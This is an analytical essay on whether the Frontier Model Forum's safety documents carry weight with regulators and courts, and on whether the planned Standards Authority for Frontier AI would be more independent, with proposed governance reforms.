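A drop in small failures doesn't show that a company has become better at preventing catastrophic ones. BP reported that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, five years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Investigators found that the company had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing slips and sprains, and neglected the risk of a catastrophic equipment failure. An AI company could similarly reduce ordinary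 jailbreaks without getting better at preventing the rare one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

The NRC can reduce the danger from a reactor by ordering it to shut down, but nobody can shut down a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Every American nuclear operator also belonged to INPO, while the Forum has only six members. An accident involving a non-member's model could damage the reputation of all AI developers, however well the members behaved. After an attack, investigators might struggle to work out which model the attacker had used, so a careless developer could escape the blame that every nuclear operator has to fear.

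The other three industries strengthened their safety bodies after highly visible disasters. The Forum's founders acted before any comparable AI disaster, which gives them a chance to prevent the first one. But they have faced less pressure to accept inspections or penalties, and even after a disaster, that pressure may not last. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, oil companies promised significant funding for research on cleaning up spills, partly through a new non-profit. The commission found that they soon forgot those commitments, and when the Macondo well blew out 21 years later, neither the industry nor the government was ready.

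## Do regulators and courts treat the Forum's documents as good practice?

No regulator or court appears to have accepted a Forum document as a benchmark for judging an AI developer. Laws passed in California and New York could still give such documents some weight, because large developers will have to describe how they incorporate the industry's consensus best practices.

An industry document can gain authority with outsiders in several ways. A regulator can recognise it as a way to comply with the law. A legislature can tell companies to take account of it. A company can promise to follow it and face penalties for breaking the promise. After an accident, a court can use it to judge whether a company was careful enough. People also cite documents just for the information in them, but such citations don't make a document a benchmark, however many there are.

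### Good practice in British safety law

British safety law has the most developed account of how a regulator recognises good practice. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Doing this from scratch for every risk would take too long, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, usually compares a company's precautions with existing good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, says that this comparison settles the great majority of cases and that good practice is developed through discussion with stakeholders.

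In HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), guidance for its inspectors, good practice means standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law. An industry therefore can't create good practice by itself. The guidance gives written sources different weights:

- Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a company on trial has not followed the relevant part of one, the court will find it at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in another way. Following the code is enough on the matters it covers.
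- HSE's own guidance is also recognised good practice, but without that legal status.
- Other sources count only if HSE recognises them. They include standards from bodies such as ISO, and guidance agreed by a body that represents an industry, such as a trade federation.

A Forum brief would be classed with trade federation guidance, so its industry origin would not disqualify it as good practice. HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. The Forum's best practices often describe what its members already do, so a British inspector would be wrong to assume from the name that they exceed legal requirements.

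HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors and now calls the earlier versions historical. It doesn't intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable. The 2003 conditions for recognising good practice are still a useful test, although HSE may reword them.

### Testing a Forum report against HSE's conditions

HSE's conditions are general enough to apply to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on safeguards, *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations*. However, HSE does not regulate frontier AI models, and there is no sign that it has assessed a Forum document. The report covers three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and models that act autonomously, for example by doing AI research.

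| HSE's condition | How the Forum's report does |
|---|---|
| It comes from a body that represents the industry | Partly. The Forum has six leading members, but xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer are outside it. |
| It takes account of risks to individuals and society, and of society's concerns | Partly. It deals with threats to the public, but the Forum held no public consultation on it. |
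| It considers costs, benefits, feasibility and how far each control reduces the risk | Partly. Members use or are researching the controls, and the report gives their known limits, but there is no pass mark. |
| It prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, and engineering controls to procedures | Doubtful. Its main advice is to combine several layers. |
| It defines its scope | Yes. It covers safeguards in models and the systems around them, and leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. |
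| It is specific enough to apply | Barely. It is in writing, but mostly as a range of options. |

HSE's preference for removing hazards needs some adapting for AI. A factory that replaces a toxic solvent with a harmless one is safer than one that gives its workers masks. The nearest equivalent is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it, instead of blocking harmful answers later. This is harder than replacing a solvent, because the same knowledge of viruses can help both a terrorist and a vaccine researcher. Guidance could still explain when a developer should remove an ability and when restricting access is enough.

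The Forum's report sets no pass mark, which is a bigger obstacle. HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide, so an inspector has to know how much protection that is. The report could help an inspector question a developer that had no filter on its model's answers, but not decide whether a filter that stops 90% of attacks is good enough.

Even recognised guidance might not be enough for frontier AI. If a single event could harm many people and the guidance doesn't fully cover the situation, HSE may expect a company to look for further measures and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments that a failure is unlikely. Its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, on major industrial hazards, warns that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. The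 same gap in the Forum's guidance would be serious, because nearly all the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack would fall on the public.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they approach ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The codified law has the same wording (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law).

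The developer has to describe its approach to "industry-consensus best practices" but does not have to adopt them. It could comply by explaining that it had reviewed the Forum's briefs and followed two of them, and probably also by explaining why it had followed none. The Legislature did not define the term or specify who decides what the practices are, and it did not name the Forum in its findings, its definitions or the framework duty. Under a separate clause, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in the reports they publish with new models.

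A Forum brief may not record an industry consensus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) says only that the biosafety brief highlights an "emerging" consensus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provides a rival record, comparing the policies of 12 companies, half of them outside the Forum. METR found safeguards on deployment in all 12 policies, security for model weights in 11, and capability thresholds in nine. All six Forum members had capability thresholds, but only three of the other six companies did, so a practice can be unanimous inside the Forum and have much less support outside it.

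SB 53 also gives industry documents more force by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will follow the Forum's advice not to rely only on filtering training data, then releases a model with no other safeguard. California could penalise it for breaking its own framework, even though the state never made the Forum's advice compulsory. If the developer had written only that it "considers" the Forum's publications, the state would have little to enforce. The developer could also drop the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

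The California Legislature's findings are the clearest evidence that industry practice has shaped AI law. The Legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so it made the practice compulsory. It credited the practice to the developers rather than to the Forum.

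### New York's RAISE Act

New York took its framework requirements from California, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also refers to "industry consensus best practices" without naming the Forum in the framework duty or the definitions. Its wording differs slightly from California's in requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these practices, so a single vague sentence about the Forum is less likely to be enough.

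New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. Nobody has tested these provisions yet. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

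The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have put industry practice under more scrutiny than the amended version does. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. To enforce it, officials would have had to decide whether following the industry's usual practice was reasonable. The amendment replaced that text with duties that are mostly about disclosure.

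ARI wants a federal law that lets agencies set formal standards and enforce them. The agencies could draw on industry best practices, including minimum safety measures. Under that arrangement, the Forum's reports would be a source for the standards, and officials would decide which parts were strict enough to adopt.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for AI developers aims higher than the industry's best practice. In the safety chapter, the European Commission uses "best practice" to mean the methods that developers of the riskiest models accept as best for assessing and reducing the risks of those models. It uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Companies that sign the code promise a state-of-the-art safety framework and tests that are at least state of the art. They also recognise that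 appropriate safety measures will often have to reach that level.

A Forum report can be good evidence of best practice in this sense, because it records what six major developers accept. It is much weaker evidence of the state of the art if it only describes what they already do. When a company relies on a particular best practice to meet the code, it must keep a justification that the EU's AI Office can ask to see. The company could cite a Forum report in that justification, but the AI Office would not have to find it convincing.

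The code cites a report on securing model weights by the American research institute RAND as an example of relevant guidance, but doesn't mention the Forum. The Forum suggested a few days to a couple of weeks for detailed tests near a danger threshold, while the code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the code's period includes designing the tests and analysing the results. But a company that planned around the Forum's range could easily allow too little time.

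The code's definition of an independent external evaluator would also exclude the Forum. The definition rules out any financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and the Forum depends on its member firms for money and directors. The EU would therefore not accept the Forum's assurance that a member's model was safe. The definition doesn't disqualify the Forum's reports, because the Forum doesn't evaluate models for the code.

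Even the code has limited legal weight. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence. A British company gets more protection from following an Approved Code of Practice. Under the AI Act, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A Forum brief has neither the legal status of the code nor that of a harmonised standard.

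### What *The T.J. Hooper* means for industry norms

Industry norms can also gain or lose force through American negligence law. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations but leaves their other legal remedies in place. If an AI-assisted attack injured someone, a court might have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, their masters would have heard a storm forecast and could have taken shelter. At the time, only one tug company on the coast was known to supply radios.

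The court held the tugs liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts therefore make the final decision on what care requires. The tug companies had no settled custom on radios, because one company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. American courts have nonetheless followed the broader principle that custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't define it.

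Hand later expressed the underlying test as a comparison of costs in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion cyberattack from 0.5% to 0.2%. The expected saving is 0.3% of $2 billion, or $6 million. A developer that left out the safeguard would fail Hand's test even if none of its competitors used it.

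Under this rule, both sides in a lawsuit can still use an industry-written benchmark as evidence. A victim could argue that a developer was careless because it ignored a clear Forum recommendation. A developer that followed the recommendation could cite this as evidence of care, though the court could still find that the whole industry was doing too little. Most of the Forum's advice, however, is too loose to help either side much.

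The Forum's descriptions of optional practices could help victims more than they help its members. The one company that supplied radios showed that they were available and affordable. Similarly, when the Forum reports that some developers write down their scoring rules before a test, a victim's lawyer can use the report as evidence that the others could have done the same. This may be another reason for the Forum to word its reports cautiously.

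Courts have also disagreed about whether an industry body is liable for weak advice. In 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a negligence finding against the American Association of Blood Banks after a patient caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had not recommended an available indirect screening test. In 1999 a California appeals court decided that the same association owed no duty of care to a patient there.

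An AI case would be harder to prove than *The T.J. Hooper*. In that case, the forecast would probably have saved the barges, but an AI developer could argue that an attacker would have used another model or succeeded without one. A judge might also decide that the developer was not responsible for a stranger's crime. These problems could defeat a claim before the court considered what the industry normally does.

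### Who cites the Forum

Citing a document shows that someone accepts it as a benchmark only if they would fault a developer for falling short of it. Among companies outside the Forum, xAI comes closest to accepting the Forum's documents in this way, because its framework refers to the Forum's red-teaming protocols. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a reference like this could have legal consequences, but it would be hard to enforce unless xAI had promised to do something specific. xAI also chose the reference itself, so it is not evidence that a regulator would accept the protocols.

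Most of the Frontier Model Forum's documented contact with the US government consists of its own contributions. The Forum lists comments it has made to NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, and it became a founding member of the institute's consortium on 8 February 2024. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, so membership was not a sign of special approval. The invitation to testify to Congress in June 2026 was not one either, since committees also invite witnesses they disagree with. There is no public evidence that NIST or a government AI institute has told developers to meet the standard in a Forum document.

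Lawmakers have also chosen not to use the Forum's definition of a frontier model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes it beside the legal definitions, which rely on the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, while California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that outperformed every model that had been in wide use for a year would be a frontier model to the Forum and above the EU's threshold, but not a frontier model in California or New York. Lawmakers had a practical reason to rely on computing, which is easier to measure than performance across a range of tests.

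The Forum may get another chance to influence California's definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. The Forum can argue for its own definition then, but the department has to consider input from industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies, along with international standards and federal rules.

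The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio chairs for a large group of governments, does not recommend policies. If it cites a Forum paper to explain how companies test models, that doesn't mean the governments accept those tests as adequate.

Academics also use the Forum mainly as a source of information or as an example of self-regulation. Even Brundage and colleagues, who offer qualified praise, do not treat its best practices as a benchmark. Researchers can also learn what companies do from the companies' own documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared a draft of the EU code with the public commitments of more than a dozen companies, using sources such as their frameworks and the reports they publish with new models. METR also worked directly from the companies'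 policies.

The Forum may have had more influence than the citations show. It published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, ten months before California enacted SB 53, and legislative staff could have read it without citing it. But the companies' own policies and the Seoul commitments already contained much of the same material, so similarities between the brief and the law wouldn't show where legislators got their ideas.

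The Forum's documents are also recent. The Forum published its first technical report on frameworks in April 2025, and courts often take years to decide a case. The lack of recognition so far is therefore weak evidence that regulators and judges have found the documents inadequate, because most have probably never had to decide.

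## Would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI be more independent?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's four founders, are planning a second organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Its work would be more demanding than the Forum's, but nothing the companies have publicly committed to would make it more independent. The idea began in July 2026 as a body with mostly independent directors, supervised by the US government. By September the companies had decided to go ahead without government supervision, and the board's make-up was still undecided.

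### How the plan came about

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had to negotiate for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow.

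On 14 July Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a permanent system. Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would work like this:

1. The body chooses benchmarks and scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and updates them as models improve.
2. A developer with such a model voluntarily shares it up to 30 days before release.
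3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. The industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent directors and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

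His model was FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American brokerage firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

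The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Claims Journal noted that the proposal left open how the regulator would assess models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

The plan then ran into opposition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August that delaying a model by even a month would put American leadership at risk, and raised concerns about the regulator in a call with President Trump. TNW's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, which drew on reporting by Politico, also describes a rival proposal from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks wanted a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings. By the end of the summer, a draft executive order had failed to win enough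 support inside the administration.

Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting regularly since July, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. On 9 September Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

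Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from this report, which relied on unnamed sources, so the details could be wrong or out of date. As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any new members.

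### What FINRA has and SAFA lacks

Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA makes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the industry, and resolves disputes. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, and US law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
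|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory membership** | Yes, for most brokerage firms | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Lacks it: no law would make a developer join |
| **Fines** | Yes, and it can expel firms | Not mentioned, but failing a test would eventually block a release | Open: the companies have announced no enforcement powers |
| **Public directors** | They outnumber the industry's | A majority of independent directors | Open |
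| **Government supervision** | The SEC | Federal oversight | Lacks it |

The lack of a supervisor matters most, because the SEC can reject a FINRA rule that is too easy on brokers, but nobody outside the industry could reject a weak SAFA rule. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, so an AI equivalent of FINRA under a different agency would probably need an act of Congress.

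Supervision would also protect the companies. Hassabis wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case, but courts have given securities self-regulators some protection from such cases because the SEC oversees them. Without a supervisor, SAFA's lawyers might advise against coordinating a slowdown, which no company can do alone.

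FINRA is not an ideal model even with all four features. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but it did not apply the label to anyone in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises people involved in securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but its list came from public records that others can check.

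FINRA also plays little part in approving new investment products before firms sell them, as TNW notes, whereas testing models before release is the main job in Hassabis's proposal. Credit-rating agencies may be a closer comparison. Bond issuers paid these agencies to rate their bonds, and the arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, draws this parallel. Nguyen and Tabassi are former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, respectively.

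The names under discussion for SAFA's leadership are more encouraging. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, also lists Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's testing centre. The companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

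None of these people is known to work for a member firm, so most would have more freedom to disagree than the company employees on the Forum's board. But Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and METR needs developers' cooperation to test their models. The companies are also drawing up the list themselves, and even a former secretary of state would have limited influence if they could decline to renew her appointment.

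### What SAFA would do

SAFA would have four main functions, all of which go further than the Forum's current work:

- **Testing before release.** SAFA would support tests by outside organisations. The working group is also discussing whether SAFA should test models itself, as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does. Some of the group think CAISI may not have enough resources. The Forum doesn't test its members' models, and its report recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate".
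- **Incident reporting.** SAFA would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. The Forum has advised lawmakers on such rules, but sharing through its own channel is voluntary.
- **Auditors' qualifications.** SAFA would set the qualifications for people and organisations that audit developers. The Forum has no equivalent.
- **Voluntary commitments.** SAFA would turn the companies' existing promises into specific standards. The Forum has mostly compared the promises.

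Suppose a developer has promised to test each model for biological risks "before deployment". The Forum might report that its members do this in various ways. SAFA could specify that the tests must cover the final version of the model and finish ten days before release. An outsider could then check whether the developer had kept its promise.

This would be an improvement, but it would also make a lack of independence more harmful. A reader can ignore a vague Forum brief. But if SAFA set an easy standard and approved the auditors who checked whether companies met it, a company with weak safeguards could get a certificate to show customers and officials.

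### What the plan says about the Forum

The three companies could have asked the Forum to take on this work. It already has staff, a board, several years of guidance and an agreement on sharing confidential information. The companies' decision to create a new body suggests they think the Forum can't do the job, or that outsiders wouldn't trust it to.

Meta may be part of the reason the founders started again with a smaller group. It was a member of the Forum in June, and Zuckerberg opposed the proposed regulator. If the Forum needs its members' unanimous approval for major changes, Meta could stop it from becoming tougher. This wouldn't explain the absence of Microsoft, though, whose chief executive liked Hassabis's proposal. The companies haven't given their reasons.

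The two bodies could also divide the work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the same three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. The Forum could keep this confidential work and the research grants, while SAFA handled standards and auditors, which need more openness.

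The Forum's jailbreak scale partly supports this view. The Forum released it in November, after the plans for SAFA became public, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all endorsed it, so they evidently still find the Forum useful. But the scale is a norm, so the companies haven't yet handed all standard-setting to SAFA. If SAFA adopts the scale or turns the Forum's briefs into firmer rules, the two bodies will probably coexist. If the Forum stops publishing best practices once SAFA opens, its founders will have replaced it with SAFA as a norm-setter.

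### Is self-regulation enough?

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had already called self-regulation "not viable" because of the conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the AI safety non-profit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the system mandatory. Henein and Bengio were responding to the July proposal, which included federal oversight and a route to compulsory testing, so their criticism applies even more strongly to the September plan.

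ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues against letting companies that could benefit from weak oversight write their own rules. It calls for mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets.

OpenAI agrees with part of this. Lehane writes that industry standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them, and asks Congress to act before it adjourns. He also endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to support either bill.

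A voluntary body can still weaken the case for a law, even if its founders want one. Sacks recommends the film-ratings model partly for this reason, arguing in August that the film association's standards had forestalled more intrusive government action. A senator who dislikes regulation could make the same argument about SAFA, whatever OpenAI says.

### Would it shut out smaller developers?

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said AI does need guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Smaller developers had made a related complaint about the government a month earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics had warned that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

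财联社 cites analysts who think compliance costs could become another barrier for small laboratories, on top of the price of computing. For example, if testing and audits cost $5 million for each new model, a company with revenue of $50 million would spend a tenth of its revenue on a single release, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025%.

Hassabis and Lehane both reply that the rules should cover only the most capable models. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and would give open-source developers seats on the board. Lehane says that safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name".

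The exemption works well for a university or a start-up well behind the leaders, but it is less helpful to the developers of the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by only months and could cross the threshold with their next release. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, but its standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. Those developers would then have to meet standards their competitors had written without them.

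The safety case for testing open-weight models before release is still strong, since nobody can recall them afterward. Gomez's objection is therefore more convincing as an argument for representation in SAFA than against the tests. Other companies already want to write their own guidance. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported on proposals from a much larger alliance. If SAFA leaves such groups out, developers may choose whichever rules suit them.

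### Would a new body delay action?

An unnamed person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's history gives the comment some support, because its founders promised an advisory board in 2023 and very likely never formed one.

TNW describes how a proposal in Washington for a mandatory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day one after companies objected. The plan for SAFA changed in a similar way, from a body that might eventually block a release to one with no announced powers.

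Lehane responds that no first step will be perfect and that waiting is the greater risk. SAFA's functions are also specific enough for outsiders to notice if it doesn't perform them. By the end of its first year, for example, it should have a published incident-reporting rule and a list of qualified auditors. The promise would be more believable if the companies set dates for both before the launch.

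### Reforms for either body

A majority of outside directors would help most when all the firms want a lenient rule, which is when the Forum's present board is weakest. If the Forum added seven outsiders to its six company directors, the firms could still win any vote by persuading one of them, but if it added twelve, the firms would have to persuade four. However, outsiders know less about unreleased models and may take longer to decide.

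The companies also shouldn't choose the outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift" at FINRA, where public directors' changing conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities. A rule against recent employment or large shareholdings in AI companies would reduce this problem, but it would also exclude some of the people who understand the technology best. Nuclear power's safety body has done well with a board of industry executives, but it has the backing of a strong regulator, which SAFA would lack.

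**A multi-year endowment** would stop the firms from threatening to withhold next year's money. The Forum had revenue of $3.0 million in the year to June 2025. Replacing that revenue with an endowment that paid out 4% a year would take $75 million, or $12.5 million from each of six firms, which they could easily afford. A body that tested models would need far more. If it cost $99 million a year, as the nuclear industry's body did in 2010, the endowment would have to be about $2.5 billion. Paying five years' costs in advance would take less, $495 million, but the body would become more cautious as the money ran out.

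Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing the costs instead. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. The division is sensible because writing standards costs much less than running large tests, so a charity or a government could afford to fund the part where bias is hardest to detect. But charities have their own opinions, and a government can cut its funding after an election.

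An endowment would not guarantee access to unreleased models. Developers now grant that access one release at a time. To guarantee it, they would have to commit to it in a contract that lasted as long as the funding.

Publishing votes and dissents is the easiest reform, and the Forum could start with its next brief. Readers could then see when one reluctant firm had weakened a recommendation. The main drawback is legal risk. If a company voted against a safeguard and an attack later succeeded without it, the victims' lawyers would want to use the vote as evidence. Firms might respond by settling their disagreements in private and then voting unanimously. Publishing the totals and the written arguments without naming the firms would avoid some of these problems, but outsiders would learn less.

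An appeals route would help people the body treated unfairly, such as an auditor it refused to approve or a small developer that disputed being labeled "frontier". Brokers can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to the courts. SAFA would have no agency above it, so it would need an outside panel whose members had taken no part in the original decision. Large companies could use appeals to delay a standard they disliked, since they can afford more lawyers. To prevent this, the standard could stay in force until the panel ruled.

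SAFA could use an existing committee's procedures. In June an ANSI-accredited committee began work on consensus standards for managing frontier AI risks, and ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited academics, governments and civil society to take part. SAFA or the Forum could publish a provisional rule quickly and then send it to this committee, where outsiders would have formal rights to object. The main benefit for everyone else is that the companies would lose control of the final text.

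**Outside audits of compliance** would address the most basic weakness. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate or their practices meet relevant standards. An auditor could check, for example, whether a developer had finished its tests before release. Certifying chemical companies' management systems had no clear effect on their emissions or accidents, so the audits would have to cover results as well as paperwork.

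The auditors would be expensive, hard to find and a security risk. Nguyen and colleagues expect any body with early access to every leading company's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the developers' premises and taking no copies away. SAFA should assign them at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

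Failing an audit also needs to have a consequence. Neither body can shut a company down, but either could publicly name any member that failed and suspend it until it fixed the problem. The founders would have to agree to this before the first audit, while none of them knew which company would fail.
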